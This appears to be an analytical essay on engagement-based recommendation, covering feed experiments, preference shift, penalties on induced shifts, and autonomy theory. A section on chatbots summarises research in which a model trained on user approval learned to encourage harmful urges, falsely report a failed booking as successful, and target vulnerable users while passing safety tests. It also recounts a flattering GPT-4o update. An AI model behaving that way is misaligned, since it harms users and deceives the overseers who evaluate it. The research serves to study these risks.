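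The researchers took posts from the accounts each person followed and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach that person's "For You" feed, which X ranks. They call this amplification. Posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society were more likely to appear in the feed, while posts expressing care for others, dependability and concern for nature were less likely to.

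They used a rank correlation to compare this with what users care about. It is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows the average correlation, by party, between each person's own ranking of the values and several other lists.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
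| Posts from accounts she follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the ranking amplifies | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What she believes the ranking amplifies | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts she reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts she likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts she replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People on X follow accounts that broadly share their values, and the ranking then tends to favour the posts that fit those values less well. This tendency is weak, with an average correlation of −0.15 across all participants. Because the ranking starts from posts that lean towards the user's values, the feed could still lean that way overall.

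Epstein and colleagues repeated the study with a plan registered in advance. The correlation was −0.20 for Democrats, close to the first result, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04. The finding is therefore fairly solid for Democrats, while the ranking seems roughly neutral for Republicans.

Their explanation centres on replies. Likes and reposts agreed with people's values, but replies hardly did, and for Democrats they leaned slightly the other way. A system that takes such replies for interest will send people more posts they object to, and they will reply to some of those. Epstein and colleagues cite the code that Twitter released in 2023, in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. (That is half the figure in the reading that CSMaP relayed.)

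The explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are thin. The engagement records cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies. If that share applies to these records, there were about 65 replies, divided between two parties. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a summary for the public, makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This is too strong as a general statement, because the likes and reposts in the study show the reverse.

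X's ranking has also changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding. He said X had since given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. No one outside X has confirmed the size of that drop, but his account of the old system is stronger evidence for the researchers' explanation than their 65 or so replies.

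The team has built a Chrome extension that reorders a feed by the values its user says she holds. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the approach, which uses the same 19 values, in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. Ranking by users' chosen values produced an order uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, so a user who switched would get a very different feed, though not necessarily a better one. Epstein told 404 Media that he worries about "value echo chambers", in which people see only what fits the values they already hold. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from survey answers carries the same risk. Epstein also guesses that many people value variety, but says he has no data on this.

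### Clicks, enjoyment and time well spent

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) gave people news articles they said they wanted and then asked how they felt about them. None of the studies discussed so far did this. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 articles. They then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the other 42.

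In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to those 42 articles, and each received a recommendation from the remaining ten. One group got the article the model predicted they would actually most want to read, another got the article it predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a control group got one at random. Participants could accept the recommendation or take a random article instead. Afterwards everyone read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who had found it appealing.

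The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. The figures below the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
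| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend an article about a salacious paternity scandal, while the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. Readers enjoyed the "actual" articles more but felt they had gained less from them. They said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service that recommended "ideal" articles. They were also slightly more willing to use that service again, which is consistent with the two-selves model, where the forward-looking self decides whether to come back.

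Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat random ones on every measure, so even articles chosen for their immediate appeal left people feeling better off than articles chosen by chance. If the three groups were about the same size, the two models picked the same article for roughly four in ten participants, so there was no conflict for them.

The experiment involved one article in one sitting. The service was imaginary, so the payments were hypothetical and nobody made a real decision about whether to return. Refusing a recommendation meant reading something random, whereas on a real platform it might mean closing the app. Both kinds of preference also came from survey questions, and a model trained on real clicks might choose different articles from one trained on what people admit they actually want to read.

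### Several weeks with a different feed

A few experiments have changed people's feeds for long enough to see whether anything else changes. The one closest to the present question is *Redesigning algorithms*, which William Brady led and Nature published in May 2026. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, lets outsiders write their own feeds, so Brady and his colleagues could build the rankings themselves. They recruited about 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and assigned each at random to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

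- an engagement-based feed, designed to resemble those of X and Meta;
- a reverse-chronological feed; or
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which moved down people who post very often and posts likely to be toxic, and moved up posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement-based feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly differently from the other groups.

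One referee who reviewed the study plan for Nature objected, in comments published with *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, that measuring what a feed shows is little more than checking that the algorithm works. The objection is fair for the diversified feed, which the designers built to reduce toxic posts. But they built the engagement-based feed to predict engagement, not outrage, so the extra outrage in it is a real finding. The result also matches the Twitter audit's, although the platform, year and algorithm were different.

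After the election, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed. Northwestern presents this as evidence that a platform can cut toxic content without driving users away. The enjoyment result supports part of that claim, but the experiment could not test whether people would leave, because its instructions required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026). Anyone who followed these instructions remained an active user regardless of what they thought of their feed. The questionnaire asked whether people intended to keep using Bluesky after the study, but this also measured a stated preference rather than behaviour.

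The same rules make the lack of change in behaviour harder to interpret, because they may have evened out differences between the groups. The referees were more worried about attitudes. The plan at that stage was for 1,600 participants, and one referee noted that an earlier experiment with 17,635 people had found effects on partisan feeling of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment with a few hundred people per group would probably miss effects that small. The referees also criticised the plan to have people open new, anonymous accounts, and the final study recruited existing users instead.

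The main contrary evidence comes from Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking and measured affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the opposing party compared with their own. Milli and colleagues report that the experiment found no significant effect between two weeks and three months after it began. The momentary changes in feeling that Twitter users reported after reading single tweets may therefore fade.

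This result is strong evidence against the idea that switching off the ranking would soon make people less hostile to each other. It is much less informative about the engagement–value gap, because a feed could spend months showing someone posts she would rather not see without changing her opinion of the other party. A chronological feed also doesn't select posts by what people value on reflection. The data that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed suggest that it can even be more one-sided, since participants of the same political leaning had more accounts in common in their chronological feeds than in their ranked ones.

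Experiments of this kind may also understate the effects of ranking. If a few thousand people switch to a chronological feed while everyone else keeps the ranked one, authors still write posts designed to get engagement, and those posts appear in both feeds. Ranking influences whom people follow as well. Over the years, both effects would make a chronological feed more like a ranked one.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) argues that switching to a chronological feed changes too much at once, and that researchers should change only the content they suspect. Its ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X moved posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in their feeds. Milli and colleagues note that users liked and shared as much as before when these posts were moved down. Like the Bluesky result, this suggests that platforms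 may be able to show less of the material many users object to without losing much engagement, at least in the short run.

A 2023 experiment on X did find political effects. According to QUT, an Australian university, researchers assigned 4,965 active American users to the "For You" feed or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and moving to "For You" shifted some users' policy priorities towards those of Republicans. This doesn't contradict the Facebook and Instagram result, which concerned dislike of the other party rather than policy priorities, and on different platforms.

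### How far to trust the survey answers

Economists usually give more weight to what people do than to what they say, because survey answers can fail to predict behaviour. People may give the answer that makes them look good or the one they think the researcher wants, and they may get tired when rating 20 tweets in a row. If people disown tastes they really have, surveys will show a gap where none exists.

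A general habit of giving respectable answers can't explain the Twitter result. Someone who says "no" too readily will do so for both timelines, so the difference between them stays much the same. The bias can create a false gap only if it applies to some kind of tweet that is more common in one timeline. Angry political tweets are an obvious candidate. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which Americans said that platforms amplify hostile content and should not. A participant with that opinion may reject an angry tweet on principle, even though she would have read it with interest, so the figure of −0.18 for political tweets could be too far below zero.

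The timeline built from survey answers is evidence against the idea that participants were merely posing. People who wanted to appear fair-minded would have turned down attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their own side. Participants mostly turned down only attacks on their own side, which does not make them look fair-minded. Similarly, people in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues who wanted to seem high-minded could have claimed to enjoy the worthier articles more, but participants said they enjoyed them less. The ratings of "better off" and "time well spent" are more doubtful. Finance tips sound more beneficial than a paternity scandal whether or not anyone acts on them, and participants gave their ratings too soon to know.

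In the X study, the values people reported matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted, so the self-reports were more than talk. Following an account is also behaviour, and it is usually more deliberate than replying to an annoying post. The conflict in this study is therefore partly between different kinds of behaviour, and a platform could learn something about it without surveying its users.

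Some of the findings depend little on what people say they want. Milli and colleagues again found that the ranking favoured anger and hostility when GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead of the participants, and Brady's team measured outrage in the Bluesky posts themselves. Even readers who put no trust in surveys should accept that engagement-based ranking promoted angry political content in both cases. However, researchers still have to ask users whether they would rather not see it.

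The existence of the gap is much more certain than its size, which depends on the question asked. Khambatta's participants preferred the "actual" articles when asked about enjoyment and the "ideal" ones when asked whether they were better off, and both are reasonable things to want from an article. These surveys also gave people little chance to reflect. Milli and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks, but someone judging her fifteenth tweet in a row may still answer nearly as quickly as she would have scrolled past it.

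## How an optimised system can change what people want

Surveys like those of Milli, Khambatta and their colleagues take what people want as given and measure how well a feed provides it. But someone who has looked at a feed every day for two years may want some things because of the feed. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed her.

Changing what someone wants is a different problem from misjudging it. Suppose a woman who likes gardening videos often ends up watching celebrity quarrels. While she still prefers gardening, a platform that sends her more quarrels is wrong about what she wants. If after a year she has come to prefer quarrels, the platform is right, and a survey would find that her engagement matches her stated wishes. So a shrinking engagement–value gap may mean that the system has learned people's preferences, or that those preferences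 have shifted towards what it offers.

### A feed can narrow while tastes stay the same

Ranking systems create a loop, because they learn from clicks and a user can click only on what they show her.

One topic can take over a feed even if the user's interests stay the same. In an invented example, a user always clicks on 12% of the sport posts she sees and 10% of the science posts. Her feed starts half sport and half science, and each week the system divides it in proportion to the previous week's clicks. Sport draws 12 of every 22 clicks in the first week, so it fills 55% of the feed in the second. The ratio of sport to science grows by a fifth with every update, and sport makes up 86% of the feed after ten updates and 97% after twenty. Anyone who looked only at the number of clicks would think she had almost lost interest in science.

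Real systems are less crude because they generally estimate the chance of a click each time they show an item, but they too have little data on material they rarely show.

The narrowing may change people's preferences if their behaviour also affects their tastes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for research across several disciplines, describes behaviour and preferences as influencing each other. It warns of a runaway loop in which a recommender nudges people towards some content and their preferences gradually follow. Biased assimilation, in which people update their beliefs towards ones close to those they already hold, could contribute to this. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers can borrow this and other ideas from the study of how opinions spread between people, or try to learn from data how preferences change.

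### Popularity ranking and Facebook's 2018 change

The loop also connects users to each other, since what one person shares affects what others see. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, model this for news about an uncertain matter, such as the benefits of a vaccine. Readers' initial opinions and articles' positions both follow bell curves centred on the truth. Before clicking, readers can tell only which side an article is on. Most favour their own side, and all are more likely to click on articles ranked near the top. After reading an article, they may "highlight" it (like or share it), but only if its position is close to their own.

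The crucial assumption is that people with extreme opinions highlight more. In the simplest version of the formula, a reader half a standard deviation from the centre has a 12% chance of being someone who highlights. At one standard deviation the chance is 39%, and at two it is 86%. Germano and colleagues base this assumption on earlier studies, including one of over 10 million American Facebook users, which found that people at the ideological extremes shared a disproportionate amount of political news but found no such pattern for sport and entertainment.

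The platform ranks articles by popularity. Each click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and each highlight adds a further η, which the platform chooses. If 2% of a moderate article's readers highlight it and 20% of an extreme article's readers do, then after 100 clicks each, the moderate article has 100 + 2η points and the extreme one has 100 + 20η. With η at 0 they tie, and with η at 10 the extreme article leads by 300 to 120. The higher score moves the extreme article up the ranking, where it gets more clicks and therefore more highlights.

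In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the articles people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. The distance between the articles chosen by the two sides rose from 1.8 to 2.8, and engagement rose too. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth", although nobody in the model tries to mislead anyone and the supply of articles is balanced. If people of all opinions are equally likely to highlight, as may be the case outside politics, a higher η instead draws readers towards the truth, because most people's opinions lie near it.

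Readers' opinions stay fixed in this model, so it explains only changes in what they see. To look for changes in the opinions themselves, Germano and colleagues turned to surveys from around January 2018, when Facebook gave shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks, which corresponds to raising η in the model.

Their Italian data consist of 26,558 interviews by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. They compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after Facebook's change. At the start, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. This share rose by about 5 percentage points more among the internet users, and the difference appeared only from the third month after the change. Their affective polarisation also rose by about 0.12 standard deviations more. (The article's text puts this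 at 0.9, but its table gives a rise of 0.067 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57.)

For the United States, the researchers compared Facebook users with users of other social media, using 11,234 responses to Pew Research Center surveys. Before the change, 19% called themselves very liberal or very conservative. That share then rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users, depending on what the researchers controlled for. One of the four estimates is not statistically significant by the usual standards.

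Neither comparison is an experiment. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so internet use stands in for Facebook use, although nearly 80% of Italian internet users were on Facebook. Italy also held a general election in March 2018. The estimates grew slightly when Germano and colleagues left out January to March, but the election result could still have affected internet users differently from non-users in later months. The American surveys identify Facebook users directly, but they include only six rounds over three and a half years. Together, the data make it plausible, but don't establish, that Facebook's change pushed some people's politics towards the extremes.

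These findings also have to be reconciled with the randomised Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020, which found no significant effect on affective polarisation. Germano and colleagues suggest that the experiment changed too few people's feeds and that three months was too short, which fits the delay in the Italian data. Still, a randomised experiment is better evidence about the short run than a comparison of survey groups. Neither kind of study measured whether people wanted different posts afterwards, which is a separate matter from how they label their politics.

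### What a system gains by changing a user

In the model of popularity ranking, the system gets no reward for changing users, but a system that also optimises for later responses can have an incentive to change them. Engineers call a recommender myopic if it maximises the response to the next item, and long-horizon if it maximises the total response over many steps. Long-horizon systems typically use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that led to more reward. The value of an item then depends on both the immediate response and the state it leaves the user in, because that state affects later responses.

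In this example with invented numbers, the gardener at first clicks on 50% of gardening videos and 20% of quarrel videos. After five quarrel videos, she gets caught up in the story and clicks on 80% of later ones. The table compares the expected clicks from two ways of filling her feed.

| Videos recommended | Clicks if all are gardening | Clicks if all are quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
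| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 100 | 50 | 77 |

A myopic ranker shows gardening every time because it has a 50% chance of a click, compared with 20% for the alternative. A long-horizon ranker can give up an expected 0.3 clicks on each of the first five videos and gain 0.3 on each video after that, so it breaks even after ten. If recommendations continue indefinitely, with a discount factor γ at each step, changing her preferences increases total discounted clicks when γ⁵ is more than one half, or γ is above about 0.87.

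The ranker can learn this by trial and error, without any concept of persuasion. Its reward does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, and would be calculated the same way if five recordings had taught a listener to love opera. Rewarding the ranker for changing people therefore does not in itself give it an incentive to harm them.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences are worth more to a platform than others. There may be more content that satisfies them, or they may be stronger and so produce more engagement. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable.

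The idea slightly predates these papers. In 2020 Krueger and colleagues described "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a learning system changes the data it will later face. Such a system may score better because its data have become easier rather than because it has improved at its task. Evans and Kasirzadeh applied similar reasoning to recommenders in 2021 and called the result "user tampering".

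One proposed remedy is to make recommenders myopic, so that they optimise only for immediate engagement. This removes the incentive to change users' preferences, but a myopic recommender can still change them, as the narrowing sport and science feed shows. A company may also reintroduce long-term optimisation by accident. If engineers try several myopic rankings for three months each and keep the one with the most engagement at the end, they will favour a ranking that happens to shift preferences in a way that increases engagement.

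### Carroll's simulation and the trust region

Carroll and colleagues wanted a way to estimate, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. They tested their method on simulated users because they could not have checked the estimates against real people's true preferences.

In the simulation, every item and every user's taste is a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At each of ten steps, the user sees a mix of items and picks one. Her choice depends on how common each item is in the mix, how much she values it, and a number β that measures how consistently she picks what she values. She is 2.7 times as likely to pick a perfect match as an equally common item at right angles to her taste if β is 1, and 55 times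 as likely if β is 4.

The researchers set β to 1 for users whose taste is at 80° and to 4 for those at 270°, which makes users at 270° far easier to serve. All users start at around 130°. At each step, their tastes move slightly towards whatever they expect future feeds to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one. A feed dominated by one kind of item therefore shifts users' tastes towards that kind. The rule for how tastes change adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

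To estimate how a recommender shifts users' tastes, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network only on data a platform would have, which is what each user saw and what she chose. The network uses her history to predict a range of likely tastes at the next step. The researchers assume a rule for how tastes lead to choices, use it to turn these tastes into a predicted choice, and train the network until its predictions match users' actual choices. They can then preview a new recommender by letting it produce a feed, drawing a choice from the network's prediction, adding that choice to the history and repeating. Averaging many such runs gives the expected path of a user's tastes.

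The assumed choice rule is a weak point. Without it, the network could not distinguish a strong taste from a habit of picking whatever is common. The estimates remained good when the rule was moderately wrong, but got worse as the rule became less accurate.

Tastes also change without any recommender, so the method needs a baseline. The ideal baseline would be how a person's tastes would develop if she could consider all the content there is and choose freely, but no such data exist. Carroll and colleagues instead use a recommender that shows a random mix, and call the result "natural" preference shift. In the simulation, users with the random feed drifted mostly towards 80°, whereas the long-horizon recommender drew them towards 270°. On a real platform, though, a random feed would be far from neutral, since it would contain a lot of whatever creators produce most.

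The last step is to penalise suspicious changes. Carroll and colleagues treat two paths as safe: her taste stays as it was at the start, or it changes as it would have with the random feed. The area around these paths is the trust region. They then value each item she picks in three ways, and the recommender's reward is the sum:

$$\text{reward} = \text{value to her now} + \text{value to her as she was} + \text{value to her as she would have become}$$

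Suppose the recommender has moved a user's taste from 130° to 270° and she picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 by her current taste, cos 140° = −0.77 by her initial taste, and cos 190° = −0.98 by the taste she would have had if she had drifted naturally to 80°. The total is −0.75, even though her engagement is as high as it can be. If her taste had stayed at 130° and she had picked an item at 100°, the three values would have been 0.87, 0.87 and 0.94, totalling about 2.7. The recommender can still leave the trust region, but its reward falls the further it goes.

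The table gives the average totals over ten steps, so the maximum in each cell is 10.

| Value of the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To users as they are at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| To users as they started | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| To users after natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

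Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items it chose had no net value when judged by users' original preferences. The myopic recommender also shifted preferences, though less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender chose items that suited users far better, judged by either their original preferences or the ones they would have developed naturally. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would consider that a slight loss, although Carroll and colleagues describe it that way.

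These results came from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A platform could hardly train an untested system on real people, so the researchers also trained recommenders using only the network's predictions. The penalised version again did much better on the combined measure (15.52 against 3.36). The network overestimated how well recommenders without a penalty would do, but its estimates still ranked them below the penalised ones.

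The simulation shows that the method can work when manipulating users increases engagement. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation to make manipulation effective, including one taste that produces especially high engagement and that the recommender can steer users towards. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users don't have.

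The trust region is cautious by design and flags welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. If a recommender introduced one person to opera and got another hooked on quarrels, both changes would look equally suspicious. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat a large departure as a reason to investigate. *Solutions to preference manipulation* argues that a full solution requires knowledge of people's meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer. Measuring how far a preference has moved also cannot establish whether it is still the person's own.

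### Looking for preference shifts on real platforms

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used public book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder for people to change their preferences. The suspicion comes from Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit from predicting behaviour and can predict it most reliably by shaping it.

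The study uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury devised in 2019. It scores a reader's preference for each category of book, such as thrillers, by adding up her ratings in a period, weighted by how well each book fits the category. It sets thresholds two standard deviations above and below her recent average. A reader counts as having changed her preference when her score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, and the barrier is the sum of her scores in between. If she scores 6, 5 and 4 on the way down, the barrier is 15. A higher barrier is supposed to mean she had to do more to make the change register.

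Among about 50,000 readers whose preferences had changed in this sense, the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years, after Rystrøm adjusted for how many ratings each reader gave. He does not claim to have found a "smoking gun". Amazon's recommendations probably depend more on browsing and purchases than on ratings, and the sample contains only very active raters. The early years have few observations, which makes the long-term trend less certain.

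The measure is also undefined for anyone who never changes, so it would miss the readers whom a coercive system had most effectively kept from changing. Nor do the data show that recommendations caused the rise. Amazon's catalogue, its customers and their reasons for posting ratings all changed over the same twenty years, and there is no similar shop without recommendations to compare it with.

According to Rystrøm, a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues compared users who followed recommendations with users who didn't on MovieLens, a film site run by a university. The films people came across became slightly less varied over time, but the decline was smaller among those who followed the recommendations. People evidently narrow their own range too, and the recommender may have slowed the process on this site. The study left out users between the two extremes, and MovieLens is non-commercial,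 so the result may not carry over to a shop such as Amazon or to a social network.

Researchers have also audited recommendation "rabbit holes", in which each suggestion leads to something more extreme. The European Commission has raised the same concern. Some audits use "sock puppets", fake accounts that follow a script. These audits can show how a feed responds to a given pattern of clicks, and so whether a path to extreme content exists. They can't show whether the feed changes what people want, because fake accounts have no tastes. It is also less clear whether real people follow such paths, since viewers of extreme YouTube channels often arrived by other routes.

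In a 2023 experiment on X, seven weeks of the "For You" feed changed some users' policy priorities. This is the clearest sign so far that a feed can change people. The experiment assigned feeds at random, which neither the Amazon study nor the surveys around Facebook's change could do. But policy priorities are different from tastes in posts, and the experiment did not test whether the change made those users more profitable.

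Of these studies, only the simulation shows a recommender learning to change its users because doing so improves its results. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the later studies of Amazon and Facebook do not measure it either. Companies do at least use methods that could learn such influence, since YouTube and Meta have both published work on reinforcement learning for recommendations. YouTube's 2012 watch-time target already covered what users did after a click, but only until the end of the session.

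### Chatbots trained on user approval

The same problem is easier to test in chatbots, because researchers can read what a chatbot says to different users. Developers have usually trained chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators. Reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, are attractive because they cost nothing and reflect what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on these reactions.

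The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. It talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more of what the users had approved of, and repeated the cycle. They tried four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What won approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
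|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the fault | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | Users who went ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even the most extreme views |

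At first the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking case, users' approval doesn't reflect what they want, because they can't see that the booking failed and would withdraw their approval if they knew. The advice case is closer to a preference shift. Users arrive undecided, the chatbot influences what they do, and it is rewarded if they say later in the conversation that they are pleased with the result.

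Williams and colleagues next set up the therapy users so that most did not reward the chatbot for supporting harmful urges. Even when only 2% of users would reward such support, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the harmful behaviour. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

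Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

All the users in this experiment were simulated, and some of the conditions favoured manipulation. The simulated users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful step, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. In the 2% test, the background information implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and a chatbot seldom has such a description of real users. A long chat history could give similar clues, though, and a larger model would probably be better at picking them up. The experiment shows that user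 approval can reward manipulation and that a model can learn it through training, but it is unknown how many real users would reward it.

OpenAI soon met a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after release because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. A small group of users had tested the update before release and seemed to like it. The episode supports the central claim of Williams and colleagues that optimising for approval is risky, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people.

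In August 2025 OpenAI stated that it judges ChatGPT less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. That is a better aim than approval in the booking conversation, because a user who wanted a ticket and didn't get one hasn't done what she came for. It helps less in the therapy-style conversation, where the user came for encouragement and got it.

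## When engagement optimisation harms autonomy

Parents, teachers and friends change what people want, and nobody counts that as a harm in itself. So it isn't enough for a critic to show that a feed departs from people's stated wishes or alters their tastes. To show that it harms their autonomy, she needs an argument about self-government, which runs roughly like this:

1. People govern themselves when they act on desires they can endorse.
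2. Engagement-based ranking selects whatever moves people, whether or not they endorse it.
3. It does so in ways they cannot easily see or resist.
4. So it weakens their self-government.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A ranking that ignores which desires people endorse may still serve those desires most of the time, just as a shop that aims only to maximise sales may sell mostly things its customers are glad to own. At best, the argument applies only when a desire the user doesn't endorse keeps her watching.

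### Desires about desires

The idea behind the first premise comes mainly from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. A person's will, in Frankfurt's terms, is the desire that actually moves her to act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug, to understand them better, but does not want to act on it.

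He then compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and she wants to act on her desire to abstain. If she takes the drug anyway, she acts on a desire that she disowns. A "wanton" addict may have the same conflict but doesn't care which desire prevails. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

On this theory, as Pomona College explains it, a person has a free will when she is free to will what she wants to will. Frankfurt adds that she must herself bring her will into line with what she wants it to be, and not owe the match to "a happy chance". The willing addict's will is therefore not free, since he would take the drug even if he wanted not to want it. But Frankfurt still holds him responsible, because he acts on a desire he has made his own.

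Frankfurt also thought that second-order volitions are what make someone a person. A lecturer at MIT calls this a bit stipulative, since an adult without them would surely still be a person. The argument about feeds doesn't depend on Frankfurt's claim.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin is less concerned with single acts than with a person's capacity to reflect critically on her first-order desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. On this view, one wasted evening matters much less than becoming less able to notice such evenings and do something about them. Dworkin also requires that her reflection be independent, meaning that other people have not shaped it by methods that subvert her judgement, such as deception.

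Other philosophers think that endorsement is not enough. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, call theories like Frankfurt's internalist, because on these theories autonomy depends on whether a person acts on motives that are truly hers. On externalist theories, it depends on whether she responds to reasons that other people could also recognise. Someone who would go on scrolling while her dinner burned fails the externalist test even if she fully endorses scrolling. Bonicalzi and colleagues think that each kind of theory captures part of autonomy. Similarly, del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, divide autonomy into authenticity and competence.

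### Which self counts

One objection is that the reflective self has no special claim to be the real one. Gary Watson pointed out in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. If a woman's craving for videos has no authority because it is just something she happens to want, then her wish to be rid of the craving has no authority either. Adding third-order desires doesn't help. Watson proposed looking instead at what she judges to be good, and Michael Bratman later proposed looking at her long-term plans.

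Sometimes a person's impulses seem to be the better part of them. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (1999) discuss Huckleberry Finn, who concludes on reflection that he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping slavery, but finds he can't. Few readers think Huck's considered judgement represents him better than his sympathy does. In a more ordinary case, a man may believe he should read about finance instead of romance only because his father sneered at romance.

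People also have poor insight into their own minds. Bonicalzi and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants missed most of the swaps and then explained a choice they had not made. For this reason, Bonicalzi and colleagues allow that a recommender may sometimes represent a person's tastes more accurately than the person can.

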